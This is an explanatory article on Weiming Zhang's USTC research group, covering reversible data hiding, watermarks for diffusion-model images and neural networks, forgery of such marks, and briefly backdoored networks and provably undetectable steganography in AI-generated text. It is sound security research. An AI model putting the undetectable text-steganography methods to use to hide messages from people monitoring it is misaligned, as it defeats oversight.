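# Weiming Zhang's group at USTC: from information hiding to AI security

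## The group and its starting point in reversible data hiding

Weiming Zhang is a professor of cyber security at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) in Hefei. He works on information hiding, the practice of placing data in images, audio, text or software with little change to how they look or work. He started on the mathematical side of the field, with codes that hide as much data as possible for a given amount of distortion. By 2018 his group had begun to apply the same methods to AI, and its later papers cover watermarks for generated images, proof of ownership for neural networks, detection of fakes and the safety of language models.

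Weiming Zhang received his doctorate in 2005 from the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, according to the computer-science bibliography DBLP, which lists 180 journal articles under his name (entry *Weiming Zhang 0001*). Nenghai Yu, his senior colleague and also a full professor at USTC, co-wrote most of the group's papers. Together they supervised several students who now do much of the work. Kejiang Chen received his doctorate in 2020 and later co-wrote Gaussian Shading, a watermark for image generators. According to Chen's page, where the latest news dates from December 2024, he is a research associate at USTC. Han Fang, who designed watermarks that survive a photograph of a screen, finished in 2021 and spent four years as a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore. According to Fang's page, he is now back at USTC as a tenure-track professor. Jie Zhang, who worked on watermarks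 for neural networks, finished in 2022 and is a research scientist at A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency. His staff page lists the protection and regulation of AI-generated content among his subjects.

### What each kind of hiding has to preserve

Steganography hides the existence of a message. The sender may permanently alter the cover (the image, text, sound or model that carries the data), but its statistics must stay ordinary so that steganalysis, the statistical detection of hidden messages, finds nothing. A watermark identifies an owner, a user or a source, and should remain readable after compression, cropping or an attempt to remove it. Reversible data hiding lets the receiver extract the data and then restore the original cover bit for bit. *Emerging Applications of Reversible Data Hiding* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives medical, military and forensic images as the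 typical covers, because even slight permanent damage to them may be unacceptable.

Data hiding involves a trade-off between capacity (how much fits), distortion (how much the cover changes) and robustness (how much processing the data survives). Writing every bit a hundred times makes the data hard to destroy but reduces capacity by 99%. Making each change stronger keeps the capacity but distorts the image more. Reversible methods usually give up robustness, since one round of lossy compression can destroy both the data and the ability to recover the original. *Reversible Data Hiding* (Ni et al., 2006) describes a partial exception, a method that tolerates high-quality JPEG compression. Its capacity is low, and it adds numbers modulo 256, so values past white wrap round to black and leave salt-and-pepper noise in the image.

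Reversibility also makes secrecy harder. Hou and colleagues explain that good steganography puts its changes in the complex, noisy parts of an image, where they are hard to notice. Reversible methods tend to use the smooth parts, because an algorithm can predict those pixels accurately, which makes room for data. Steganalysis therefore easily detects traditional reversible hiding.

### How much data fits

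Ton Kalker and Frans Willems found the limit in *Capacity bounds and constructions for reversible data-hiding* (2002). Call a symbol of the cover X and the same symbol after hiding Y. The entropy H measures, in bits, how unpredictable a symbol is: a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that nearly always lands heads has an entropy close to 0. The most data that anyone can hide reversibly, per symbol, is

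maximum of H(Y) − H(X),

where the maximum runs over all rules for changing symbols that keep the average distortion within the allowed limit.

In *Coding Theorems for Reversible Embedding*, Willems and Kalker (2003) prove this in a few lines by counting bits. A marked sequence of N symbols can hold at most N·H(Y) bits. The receiver has to recover both the message and the original cover from that sequence alone. The cover takes up N·H(X) bits, so only the remaining bits are available for the message. To show that codes can reach this rate, Willems and Kalker use a 1980 theorem by Gelfand and Pinsker about a sender who knows in advance what interference the signal will meet. They treat the cover as the interference.

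If 90% of the symbols in a cover of zeros and ones are zeros, and at most 10% of all symbols may be changed, the best rule is to leave the ones unchanged and turn a ninth of the zeros into ones. The share of ones then rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the capacity is H(0.2) − H(0.1) = 0.722 − 0.469, or about 0.25 bits per symbol. If the cover did not have to be restored, the same limit on changes would allow 0.469 bits per symbol, so reversibility reduces the capacity by almost half in this case.

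Requiring reversibility can remove all of the capacity. If zeros and ones are equally common and independent, H(X) is already 1 bit and H(Y) cannot exceed that, so no data can be hidden. In ordinary steganography, which is not reversible, the same cover can still carry 0.469 bits per symbol when 10% of the symbols are changed. Zhang had studied this irreversible problem in *Steganographic Codes*, a paper from the year of his doctorate that rates a code by its "hiding redundancy", the gap between the capacity and the amount the code hides. In his work on reversible codes, he set out to close the same kind of gap.

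Predictable covers hold the most hidden data, so a practical scheme for images predicts each pixel from its neighbours and works on the prediction errors rather than the raw pixel values. Most errors are near zero, so their histogram has a sharp peak and their entropy is low. The scheme hides data by changing the errors, for instance by shifting part of the histogram sideways to open an empty slot beside the peak.

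### Recursive codes

Kalker and Willems also proposed a way of building codes, in which each block of the cover carries the data needed to restore the block before it. With the cover from the example, cut into blocks of 1,000 symbols, it goes like this:

1. Each block has about 900 zeros and 100 ones. In the first block the sender turns 100 of the zeros into ones, and the choice of which 100 spells out the message. There are enough possible choices to encode about 450 bits.
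2. The marked block now has 200 ones, half of them original and half new. Nobody can tell which is which by looking, but one bit for each of them would settle it, so restoring the block takes 200 bits.
3. The sender writes those 200 bits into the second block, which also has room for about 450. That leaves 250 bits for new message.
4. The data for restoring the second block goes into the third, and so on. The last block has no successor, so the sender has to treat it with some simpler reversible method.

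The receiver starts from the last block and works backwards. Once a block is restored, the receiver knows where its original zeros were and can read its hidden bits, some of which restore the block before it. The net gain is 250 bits for every 1,000 symbols, which equals the bound. The construction also shows why reversible hiding is so fragile, because if one block is damaged, the receiver cannot restore any block before it.

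The scheme lacked an efficient method for the first step, turning message bits into a choice of zeros with the right statistics. Zhang, Biao Chen and Yu improved the construction in 2011 so that it came close to the bound. Their *Improving Various Reversible Data Hiding Schemes Via Optimal Codes for Binary Covers* (2012) generalised the idea by using a decompression algorithm to hide the data. An encrypted message, like a well-compressed file, looks like a run of fair coin tosses, so the sender can feed it to a decompressor tuned for sequences in which one symbol in nine is a one. The output has those proportions, and the sender writes it over the zeros of the block. The receiver compresses the sequence again to recover the message. Zhang, Chen and Yu proved that these codes reach the bound for binary covers as long as the compression algorithm reaches the entropy, meaning that it wastes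 no bits. They also used the codes to reduce the distortion of existing schemes for ordinary, JPEG and black-and-white images.

For grey-scale signals, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2013) proved in *Recursive Histogram Modification* that their method approaches the bound for long sequences of independent symbols, again provided that the compression is perfect. They call reversible data hiding and lossless compression equivalent in the sense that any improvement in compression also improves hiding, and once the compressor is perfect, changing the code can bring no further gain.

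The theorem is strong but covers only half of the problem. Prediction errors in a real photograph are not fully independent, and the proof does not cover the choice of predictor, which determines the starting entropy. In the experiments, gains were larger for larger images, as expected from a result about long sequences. The bound itself seems secure. Balado (2015), in *Optimum Reversible Data Hiding and Permutation Coding*, derived it for binary covers in a different way, by approximately counting combinations. But the bound is based on average distortion per pixel, which is a poor guide to what people see. *Computation and Critical Transitions of Rate-Distortion-Perception Functions With Wasserstein Barycenter* (2024) therefore adds a limit on perceptual change to the same formula, aiming for better-looking images at the same capacity.

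The group also used the recursive codes to make hidden data harder to detect by steganalysis. Hou and colleagues describe reversible steganography for what they call covert storage, in which an image serves as a secret disk that its owner can erase and reuse. They assign a higher penalty to changes in smooth regions than in noisy ones, sort the pixels into classes by penalty, calculate the best rule for changing the pixels in each class, and run the recursive code on each class separately. This shifts the changes towards noisy regions, where they are harder to detect, and the owner can still restore the image exactly.

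### Hiding data in encrypted images

Suppose the owner of a picture encrypts it before uploading it to a server, and the server's operator wants to attach a label without seeing the content. Good encryption makes the pixels look like noise, so H(X) is at its maximum and the bound leaves no room for reversible hiding in the encrypted file alone. Early methods altered the encrypted file anyway. After decryption, the receiver had to judge which version of each altered patch looked more like a natural image. The receiver sometimes guessed wrong, which caused errors in the data or the picture.

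Kede Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2013) avoided the guesswork by changing the order of the steps, in a method they called reserving room before encryption. The owner takes the lowest bits of the pixels in one region, hides them in the rest of the image with an ordinary reversible method, and then encrypts the whole image. The lowest bits of the chosen region are now spare, so the server operator can overwrite them with data. A receiver with both the data key and the image key can recover the data and the image without error.

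At the same image quality, for example a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, the method carried more than ten times as much data as earlier methods. This ratio measures how close a changed image is to the original. *A Survey on Reversible Data Hiding for Uncompressed Images* (2024) lists it and capacity as the two usual measures of a reversible scheme. A higher ratio means a closer match, and people begin to see the damage below about 30 decibels. The method requires the owner's cooperation, so a server that receives an image encrypted in the normal way cannot use it. Zhang has continued to work on the subject, and DBLP lists another paper of his on reversible hiding in encrypted images from 2025.

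### Misleading a network, reversibly

An adversarial example is an image with small, calculated changes that people hardly notice but that make a neural network misclassify it. Most researchers treat such images as a threat, but *Reversible Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Zhang's group, uses them to protect privacy. Companies run classifiers on the photographs people upload, and an adversarial version would mislead those classifiers. But many people also use social networks and cloud disks as a backup and want to be able to recover the original photograph.

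Liu and colleagues compute an adversarial example, take the difference between it and the original image, and hide that difference in the adversarial example with recursive histogram modification. To restore the original, the user extracts the difference, recovers the exact adversarial example and subtracts the difference from it. Hiding the data changes the image a second time, but most of the images still misled the VGG-16 classifier in a test on 10,000 images from the ImageNet collection. The success rate fell from 99.4% to 95.8% with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that works, and from 98.8% to 84.2% with DeepFool, which stops as soon as the classification changes.

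Strong perturbations cause a worse problem, because they take more bits to describe and the image's capacity is limited. *Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Reversible Image Transformation* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019, with Zhang as corresponding author) gives the example of a panda photograph that could hold 114,986 bits, when storing a strong perturbation would have taken 316,311. The paper's method avoids storing the perturbation. It cuts the original and the adversarial example into small blocks, pairs blocks from the two images that have a similar spread of pixel values, and then shifts the brightness of each original block and rotates it to resemble its partner. The transformed image looks like the adversarial example, and only the list of pairings, shifts and rotations has to be embedded in it. For the panda, that list took 105,966 bits, about 9,000 fewer than the image could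 hold.

In tests on 5,000 images and another classifier, Inception v3, the disguise misled the network far more often when the perturbation was strong:

| Attack | Storing the difference | Disguising the original |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack, weaker setting | 35.2% | 70.8% |
| Iterative gradient attack, stronger setting | 81.0% | 94.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 50 | 52.7% | 81.0% |
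| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 100 | 55.0% | 94.8% |

The order was reversed for DeepFool. Its perturbations are so small that storing the difference takes fewer bits than storing the list, and the additional changes easily undo them.

This work is still some way from practical use as privacy protection. In both papers, the attack had full access to the network it misled, but someone uploading a photograph does not know which classifier a company runs. The 2018 tests covered only one network. Recovery also requires an unaltered file, so it would fail if a platform recompressed uploads. A company that knows the method could restore the photograph too, so the user would have to encrypt the hidden data.

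### Checking that a network is intact

The same idea works with a neural network as the cover. Many people download trained networks, and someone may have tampered with one along the way, for example by adding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network misbehave on chosen inputs. Conventional watermarks in the weights do not help much against this because they permanently alter the network, and an integrity check should restore exactly what the developer released.

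*Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication* (Guan, Feng and colleagues, 2021), another paper with Zhang and Yu, hides data in a network's weights. The method first selects weights that matter little to the output, using a criterion from pruning, the practice of deleting such weights to make a network smaller. It then forms a sequence of whole numbers with a peaked histogram from these weights and hides the data by shifting the histogram, as in an image. The data is a SHA-256 hash of the original network, a 256-bit fingerprint that changes completely if a single weight changes. To check the network, the user extracts the hash, restores the weights, computes the hash again and compares the two.

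The restored weights matched the originals exactly. While the mark was in place, classification accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point according to the abstract, although the detailed results include one drop of 0.6 points. A later paper, *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023), criticises existing reversible methods for weak usability, capacity and fidelity. It proposes instead to hide the bits by rounding each weight to one of two interleaved grids of values, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1.

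The watermark is fragile by design. Fine-tuning the network destroys it, so it cannot prove ownership of a stolen copy. A bare hash also does not stop an attacker who knows the method, since he could alter the network, compute a new hash and embed that. Preventing this takes a secret key or a digital signature. A developer could catch the same changes by publishing the hash on the download page and leaving the weights alone, but the reversible watermark stores the hash inside the network, so it is still there when somebody passes the file on without the page.

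## Undetectable marks in generated images

A diffusion model starts each image from a latent, an array of Gaussian random numbers. In Gaussian Shading, which Zhang's group presented in 2024, the operator uses a hidden message to choose these numbers, provided that they still look random. Reversible hiding is impossible in a purely random cover, but randomness is the best place to hide a message in a generated image because nobody needs to restore the numbers the model would otherwise have used.

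### What counts as undetectable

The standard comes from steganography. Take any efficient test A, meaning a program that receives an image and outputs 1 or 0 in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the secret key. A scheme is undetectable if every such test outputs 1 almost equally often for marked and unmarked images:

|Pr[A(marked) = 1] − Pr[A(unmarked) = 1]| < negl(ρ)

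Here ρ is the length of the key, and negl(ρ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the key gets longer. In *Gaussian Shading*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) adapt this definition to watermarks and call a scheme that meets it performance-lossless. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) describes undetectability and steganographic secrecy as identical. In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that the word "undetectability" can mislead, because whoever holds the key can still detect the mark.

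The definition also covers image quality, because if marked images did worse on a score that a computer can calculate quickly, that score could be used to distinguish them from unmarked images. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, add that a mark on a finished picture cannot meet this standard without further assumptions, since anyone who has the original can see that the two files differ. A mark added during generation avoids this problem because there is no unmarked original to compare.

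The group had already met the standard for hidden messages in AI-generated text. Its scheme Discop (2023) leaves the distribution of the model's output unchanged, according to *SparSamp* (2025), and a 2024 survey in *Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* listed it as one of only two practical schemes that satisfied the computational definition of security. The group's later scheme, SparSamp, kept the guarantee and addressed Discop's limits on speed and capacity.

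### How Gaussian Shading works

The versions of Stable Diffusion used in the 2024 tests generate a 512-by-512-pixel image from a latent of 16,384 numbers, arranged in four 64-by-64 channels. Yang and colleagues arrange the watermark's 256 bits in four 8-by-8 grids, one for each channel. They fill each channel with 64 copies of its grid, so every bit appears 64 times.

The ChaCha20 stream cipher then encrypts all 16,384 bits. Without this step, the copies of a bit would all push the latent in the same direction, and a simple test could find the pattern. After encryption, the bits look like independent coin tosses to anyone without the key.

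Each position in the latent can carry l encrypted bits, which together form a whole number i between 0 and 2^l − 1. The operator draws a fresh random number u between 0 and 1 and sets the latent value to

z = Φ⁻¹((u + i)/2^l),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z. The formula cuts the bell curve into 2^l slices of equal probability. The number i picks the slice, and u picks a place within it. From there the model turns the latent into a picture as usual, with no retraining and no change to its weights.

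To read the mark, the verifier runs the model backwards to estimate the latent, using an empty prompt because people rarely share the prompt with the picture. At each position, the verifier computes i = ⌊2^l Φ(z)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The verifier then decrypts the result and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit.

With l = 1, the curve is divided into two slices, its negative and positive halves. Suppose the encrypted bit is 1 and u is 0.3. Then z = Φ⁻¹(0.65), or about 0.385. If compression and inexact inversion change this to 0.10, then 2Φ(0.10) is about 1.08, which rounds down to the correct bit, 1. If they change it to −0.10, then 2Φ(−0.10) is about 0.92, which rounds down to 0, and the bit is misread. Only the sign matters, so the verifier does not need the exact latent, as *RAIN* (2026) observes.

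Voting corrects many such errors. If each of 64 independent readings were right 70% of the time, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Errors cluster in real images, so the true figure is lower, but more copies also improved accuracy in the experiments. With 4,096 bits and four copies of each, Yang and colleagues read 94% of the bits correctly from untouched images and 73% after distortion. With 256 bits and 64 copies of each, they read 99.99% and 97%. Packing two bits into each position doubled the 256-bit mark to 512 bits but reduced accuracy after distortion to 86%.

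These limits come from damage to the image. Undetectability itself leaves far more room, as a formula from He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, makes clear. For a watermark that leaves the output distribution unchanged, with m possible messages and a false positive rate of at most α, the smallest achievable error rate is the sum over all outputs x of

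max(Q(x) − α/m, 0),

where Q(x) is the probability of x. Errors are unavoidable only when some outputs are so predictable that Q(x) exceeds α/m. For a 256-bit message and a false positive rate of one in a million, α/m is about 2^−276. Any given pattern of 16,384 random signs has a probability of 2^−16,384, so the bound is nowhere near binding.

### Why no test can find the mark

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the sampling formula produces an ordinary latent when its bits are truly random. If i is equally likely to take each of its values, every slice of the bell curve comes up equally often, so z has exactly the standard Gaussian distribution.

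The second part accounts for the bits coming from a cipher. Suppose that some efficient test could tell marked images from unmarked ones. An attacker on the cipher could then take a string of bits of unknown origin, run it through the sampling formula, the diffusion model and the decoder, and apply the test to the resulting image. Every step runs in polynomial time. The image would be marked if the string came from ChaCha20 and unmarked if the string was truly random. The test would thus distinguish the cipher's output from random bits, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can do.

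The argument holds regardless of how the diffusion model works, so a better image classifier could not invalidate it. However, it requires fresh encrypted bits for every image.

### The 2024 tests

Yang and colleagues compared the scheme with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. Two of those earlier methods represent the main alternatives at the time. Tree-Ring writes a pattern of concentric rings into the frequencies of the latent, which shows only that a mark is present. Stable Signature retrains the decoder, the part of the model that produces the final pixels, so that every picture contains a fixed message.

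An image counts as marked if enough of the extracted bits match the mark. In an unmarked image, each bit matches with probability one half, so the operator can calculate the threshold for any false positive rate. For a rate of one in a million, about 65% of the bits in a 256-bit mark must match. Yang and colleagues checked the calculation on 50,000 ordinary photographs and found it accurate.

The table gives the range across the three model versions, with 1,000 images per method. The nine distortions included strong JPEG compression, cropping, blur, noise and brightening.

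| | Gaussian Shading | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the mark | 256 bits | presence only | 48 bits |
| Detected, untouched | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detected, distorted | 99.6–99.8% | 89.4–90.6% | 49.6–50.5% |
| Bit accuracy, distorted | 97.2–97.5% | – | 74.7–75.2% |
| t-value for image quality | 0.36 | 2.58 | 2.48 |

Tree-Ring failed almost completely against added Gaussian noise and brightening but detected at least 97% of images after every other distortion. Stable Signature had slightly higher bit accuracy than Gaussian Shading after random cropping. Its 256-bit version failed to train, so Yang and colleagues used the public 48-bit model. A mark that short needs 41 of its 48 bits (85%) to match to reach the same false positive rate, so part of its low detection rate comes from its length.

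The last row is based on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of a set of generated images are from those of real photographs. The t-value compares the gap between marked and unmarked sets with chance variation, and a value above about 2.1 counts as a real difference. Tree-Ring and Stable Signature exceeded that threshold, but the effect was small, with an FID of about 25.4 compared with 25.2 for unmarked images.

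To trace images to users, the operator gives each user a different mark. Yang and colleagues identified the right user among a million registered users almost every time under most distortions, and 95% of the time after brightening.

### How lossless is lossless?

The proof requires a new key, or at least a new stretch of cipher output, for every image. If the operator reuses the same key and message, the encrypted bits never change, and every latent has the same 16,384 signs. The mark is still undetectable in a single image, since any pattern of signs is as likely as any other, but it can be detected across a collection of images because their starting latents all share the same pattern.

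Gunn and colleagues concluded from the published code that the 2024 quality figures came from drawing a new key for every image. They repeated the test with one key for all images. On a standard collection of user prompts, the FID rose from 63.5 without a mark to 69.9 with Gaussian Shading. Pictures made from the same prompt also became more alike, with the average perceptual difference between them falling from 0.76 to 0.65. An image classifier trained on 15,000 examples identified the marked pictures perfectly.

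*Gaussian Shading++* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the group's follow-up paper, confirms the statistical problem. In its tests on 80,000 latents generated with a fixed key, the original scheme failed all five checks of whether they were Gaussian. The effect on quality is less certain. The paper calls it significant but reports a t-value of 1.0, well below the threshold for significance. The loss of variety among pictures from one prompt is the clearer harm, and it matters to users who generate many versions and choose the best.

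Using a fresh key for each image complicates verification, because a verifier who finds a picture online does not know which key belongs to it. The operator would have to try every key ever issued, and each attempt adds a chance of a false positive.

### Pseudorandom codes

Gunn and colleagues solved this with a pseudorandom code, a type of error-correcting code that Miranda Christ and Gunn had introduced earlier in 2024. An ordinary error-correcting code adds structure to a message so that a receiver can repair errors, and anyone can detect that structure. A pseudorandom code hides the structure from anyone without the key. To them, any number of messages encoded with the same key look like random bits.

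The key contains a secret list of small groups of positions, three to a group in the experiments. An encoded message has an even number of ones in every group, except for random errors the encoder adds on purpose. The detector counts how many groups pass this check. In a random string, about half do. If 10% of the bits are wrong, a group of three passes about 76% of the time, and if 30% are wrong, about 53%, so reliable detection requires combining many groups. Larger groups hide the structure better but pass less often. Groups of two would make the mark more robust, but Gunn and colleagues note that fast attacks can then detect it.

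To mark an image, the operator draws ordinary Gaussian numbers, keeps their sizes and takes their signs from the code. With one key for all images, the FID on the same prompts was 63.7, close to the 63.5 of unmarked images, and the classifier did no better than guessing on images outside its training set. The mark carried 512 bits robustly, and up to 2,500 if nobody altered the image.

The software provides a weaker guarantee than the theorem because the experimental settings do not meet the conditions of the proof. Gunn and colleagues advise against using the scheme where undetectability is critical.

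### Gaussian Shading++

The group's reply combines the two ideas. Yang and colleagues split the latent in half. One half uses a pseudorandom code to hold a 32-bit seed, chosen at random for each image. The seed and a permanent secret key generate the cipher stream that encrypts the other half, which carries 32 copies of each bit of the 256-bit watermark. The verifier recovers the seed first and uses it with the key to decrypt the watermark. *SemBind* (2026) classifies this scheme and the code of Gunn and colleagues as undetectable over many images, and the original Gaussian Shading as undetectable for a single image.

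The proof also assumes that the seed's length grows with the key's, but the software uses random 32-bit seeds, so a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 images. Two images with the same seed have closely related signs, which a patient observer could in principle notice. A longer seed or a counter that never repeats would prevent this, and Wang and colleagues use a counter in their version.

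Gaussian Shading++ also weights each vote by its reliability. The original method counts every sign equally, although a latent value close to zero is weak evidence of the bit it encodes. In the new decoder, an estimate of 0.10, as in the example above, counts as 0.04 of a vote, and an estimate of 2.0 counts as 0.70. In the group's tests, the weighting raised bit accuracy after blurring from 94.8% to 97.2% and made little difference in the other tests.

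The next table shows detection rates on 500 images at a false positive rate of one in a million, with fixed keys throughout.

| Distortion | Gaussian Shading | Pseudorandom code | Gaussian Shading++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 95.0% | 97.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 100% | 84.6% | 97.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 87.8% | 91.8% |
| Median filter | 100% | 88.6% | 96.4% |

Making marks undetectable across many images makes them somewhat less robust. The original Gaussian Shading is the hardest to damage because it fills the whole latent with repeated copies of the mark and doesn't depend on a seed. Gaussian Shading++ stores a seed in half of the latent, and if the verifier can't read it, the other half is useless even if it is intact. The new scheme's advantage over the pseudorandom code alone grows when users change the guidance scale, a setting for how closely the picture follows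 the prompt. At a scale of 15, the verifier detected 78% of blurred images marked with Gaussian Shading++, compared with 43% for the code alone.

*Gaussian Shannon* (2026) uses Gaussian Shading and the pseudorandom-code watermark as its state-of-the-art baselines. The group has continued this work with *T2SMark* (2025), which *OSI* (2026) lists with the subtitle "Balancing robustness and diversity in noise-as-watermark for diffusion models".

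### Forged marks

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Such a mark is useful as evidence only if outsiders cannot fake it. A forged mark could make an innocent user appear responsible for a harmful picture, or make a genuine photograph look AI-generated.

Undetectability does not prevent forgery. The mark lies in the latent, and anyone with a similar enough model can estimate a picture's latent without the key. A forger can therefore copy the mark from one genuine picture to other content. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the 2024 paper and advised operators to keep their models private.

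Gaussian Shading++ adds a digital signature for cases where third parties need to check marks themselves. Of the mark's 256 bits, 32 identify the user and 224 hold the operator's signature on that identity. The signature does not cover the picture, so a perfect copy of the mark would also carry a valid signature. The signature protects against forgery because forged marks tend to contain errors, and a single wrong bit makes the signature invalid.

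How much signatures help depends on the forger's model. When the forger used an older version of Stable Diffusion, signatures cut the success rate of the basic forgery from about 89% to between 36% and 48%. When the forger used the operator's own version or a closely related one, the rate fell only from 94% to about 83%. Forgery with SD-XL, which has a different design, failed with or without signatures.

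The same strictness also hurts honest users. After blurring, the share of genuine images that a verifier could trace fell from 98% to 16%. Letting the public check images also makes the mark detectable, because anyone can then run the detector.

Wang and colleagues tie the mark to the content of the picture. Gaussian Shading++ and the pseudorandom code use only the signs of the numbers in the latent, which leaves their sizes free. The operator first generates a draft image, computes a 128-bit summary of what it shows, and writes this summary into the sizes without changing their distribution, then generates the final image from the adjusted latent. A verifier who finds a valid mark compares the stored summary with the picture, and a mismatch indicates a forgery. An ordinary detector would either accept the picture or dismiss it as unmarked, and the operator would not learn of the attempted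 forgery.

Wang and colleagues tested this on both base schemes against forgers who had the operator's own model. The detector accepted at most 1.8% of newly generated forgeries and none of the marks copied onto existing photographs. SemBind, an earlier defence that links the signs to the content, accepted up to 46.2% and 55.0% respectively. The new detector still accepted at least 99% of genuine images. Generation takes about twice as long, and the operator has to keep the network that computes the summaries secret.

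Removal is a separate problem because hiding a mark from observers does not hide the detector's decision rule, as Lee and Chang (2026) explain in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*. A detector that the public can query reveals more of that rule. Their scheme secretly changes the rule for each image. They prove that an efficient attacker who may query the detector in batches can then do no better than one who adds random noise about 1.4 times as strong.

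## Marks that survive copying, on screens and in stolen models

The robustness figures for Gaussian Shading cover only the nine distortions that the group tried. Robustness always refers to a channel, a list of the things that may happen to a marked file and how severe each may be. Write E for the embedder, which hides a message m in a cover x, and D for the decoder. A mark is robust to a channel T with failure rate ε if

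Pr[D(T(E(x, m))) = m] ≥ 1 − ε.

A mark that survives the processing in T may not survive other processing. Undetectability can rest on the security of a cipher, but designers usually have to measure robustness. A mark can also have either property without the other. A large logo across a photograph is very robust but visible to everyone, while an encrypted mark that stores each bit only once may be undetectable but disappear at the first compression.

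### Photographing a screen

An employee who photographs a confidential drawing on a monitor copies neither the file nor its metadata. A mark in the displayed picture can still identify the account that opened it, if the mark survives being photographed. In *Screen-Shooting Resilient Watermarking*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) analysed three kinds of damage. The lens distorts the geometry, which moves pixels away from the positions where the decoder reads them. Uneven light washes out fine detail. Moiré, a ripple pattern caused by interference between the screen's pixel grid and the camera's sensor grid, adds false detail.

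Their scheme handles geometric distortion by using keypoints, distinctive spots that can be found again in a distorted copy of the image. It finds them with a variant of SIFT, a standard algorithm for this task, and writes the message as a small template into several regions that the keypoints locate. The decoder finds these regions in the photograph and extracts a message from each. Light and moiré may ruin some copies of the message, but one complete region can be enough. The decoder has no way to identify the intact copies in advance, so it compares them with each other. The embedder also strengthens the keypoints, which makes reading the mark faster and more accurate.

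Ma, Fang and colleagues (2025) later tested this scheme in *RoPaSS*, where it read 95.7% of the bits with a phone 20 cm from the screen and 83.4% at 60 cm.

### Training through the damage

Newer schemes learn the design by training two neural networks together. An encoder adds the mark, a distortion layer damages the image, and a decoder tries to read the message. The encoder learns to put the mark where it will survive the damage. This works only if training can trace how a small change in the encoder affects the distortion layer's output.

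JPEG compression breaks that connection because it rounds the image's frequency coefficients. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the encoder gets no signal about how to improve. Earlier designers replaced JPEG with a smooth approximation, for example one that deletes the high frequencies, but the networks learned to withstand the approximation and failed on real JPEG files.

*MBRS* (Jia, Fang and Zhang, 2021) randomly applies real JPEG, simulated JPEG or no distortion to each small batch of training images. After training with simulated JPEG alone, the decoder misread 35.7% of the bits under real compression at quality 50, where guessing would misread 50%. Training with all three kinds of batch reduced the error to 0.004%. Real compression accounts for nearly all of this gain, since training with only real JPEG and undistorted batches reduced the error to 0.0084%. The encoder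 still receives no signal from the decoder on the real JPEG batches. Jia and colleagues credit the optimiser's momentum, which keeps the encoder moving in the direction it learned from the other batches.

In the same experiments, robustness depended closely on the chosen channel. Training at quality 10 instead of 50 reduced the errors at quality 10 from 26% to 15%, but raised those at quality 50 from 0.03% to 0.19%. Another version, trained on several distortions including cropping, misread 0.003% of the bits after blurring and 45.9% after severe cropping. Cropping caused so many errors because the architecture stored each bit in one small area of the image. Adding a layer that spread every bit across the whole image reduced the cropping errors to 4.2%. The message was also shorter, at 30 bits instead of 64, which may explain part of the improvement.

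### When the photograph shows only part of the picture

Fang, Zhang and others extended the approach to cameras in 2022 with PIMoG, a distortion layer that simulates photographing a screen. Like most screen marks, it still relies on the edges of the picture to determine how the photograph is shifted, scaled and tilted, and a close-up doesn't show those edges.

Ma and colleagues build the missing reference into the mark. The encoder makes one small block and flips it horizontally, vertically and both ways to fill a four-by-four grid, which has nine centres of symmetry. One network estimates the mark in the photograph, a second finds the centres of symmetry, and a third compares their positions with the original ones to calculate the correction. Without this correction, every network they tried stayed below 60% accuracy when trained on partial photographs.

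RoPaSS correctly read 96.3% of its 30 bits with the whole picture in the frame, 93.6% with half of it, and 85.6% with 30% of it. Hidden Code, the only competing scheme with a method for locating a partial mark, did no better than chance once a tenth of the picture was missing. With half of the picture in view, tilting the phone lowered RoPaSS's accuracy to between 86% and 90% at angles up to 30 degrees, and to between 69% and 78% at 40 degrees.

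These figures are good enough for an investigation but are weak evidence against one person. To keep the chance of a false match with a single suspect below one in a million, 28 of the 30 bits (93%) must agree, which is about the average accuracy for half a picture. Checking thousands of employees multiplies the risk. The test was also small, since the accuracies for whole pictures are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests eight images of 30 bits each. The paper lists Weiming Zhang under both USTC and a company, the Institute of Hefei High Dimensional Data Ltd.

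### Copying a model through its outputs

An attacker can copy a neural network without seeing its weights by sending it many inputs, collecting the outputs, and training another network on the pairs. This surrogate attack is a particular risk for image-processing models because their training data is expensive to produce. Each example needs a correct value for every pixel, as in chest X-rays with the ribs removed.

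*Model Watermarking for Image Processing Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), led by Jie Zhang, treats the attack as another channel that the watermark must survive. The owner hides the same invisible mark δ in every output. If the original model turns an input a into M(a), the thief trains a surrogate model on images that are roughly M(a) + δ, so a surrogate that matches them perfectly must also reproduce δ.

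Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) call this a theoretical guarantee in an extended version, *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking*, but that is too strong. The argument shows that learning the mark lowers a surrogate's training error, but the reduction is tiny. In the X-ray task, the mark changes pixels by about 1 level out of 255, while a typical surrogate's outputs are off by about 14. The same argument applies to marks from HiDDeN, an earlier neural scheme, yet they did not carry over to any of the four surrogate architectures tested. A conventional 64-bit mark carried over to only one.

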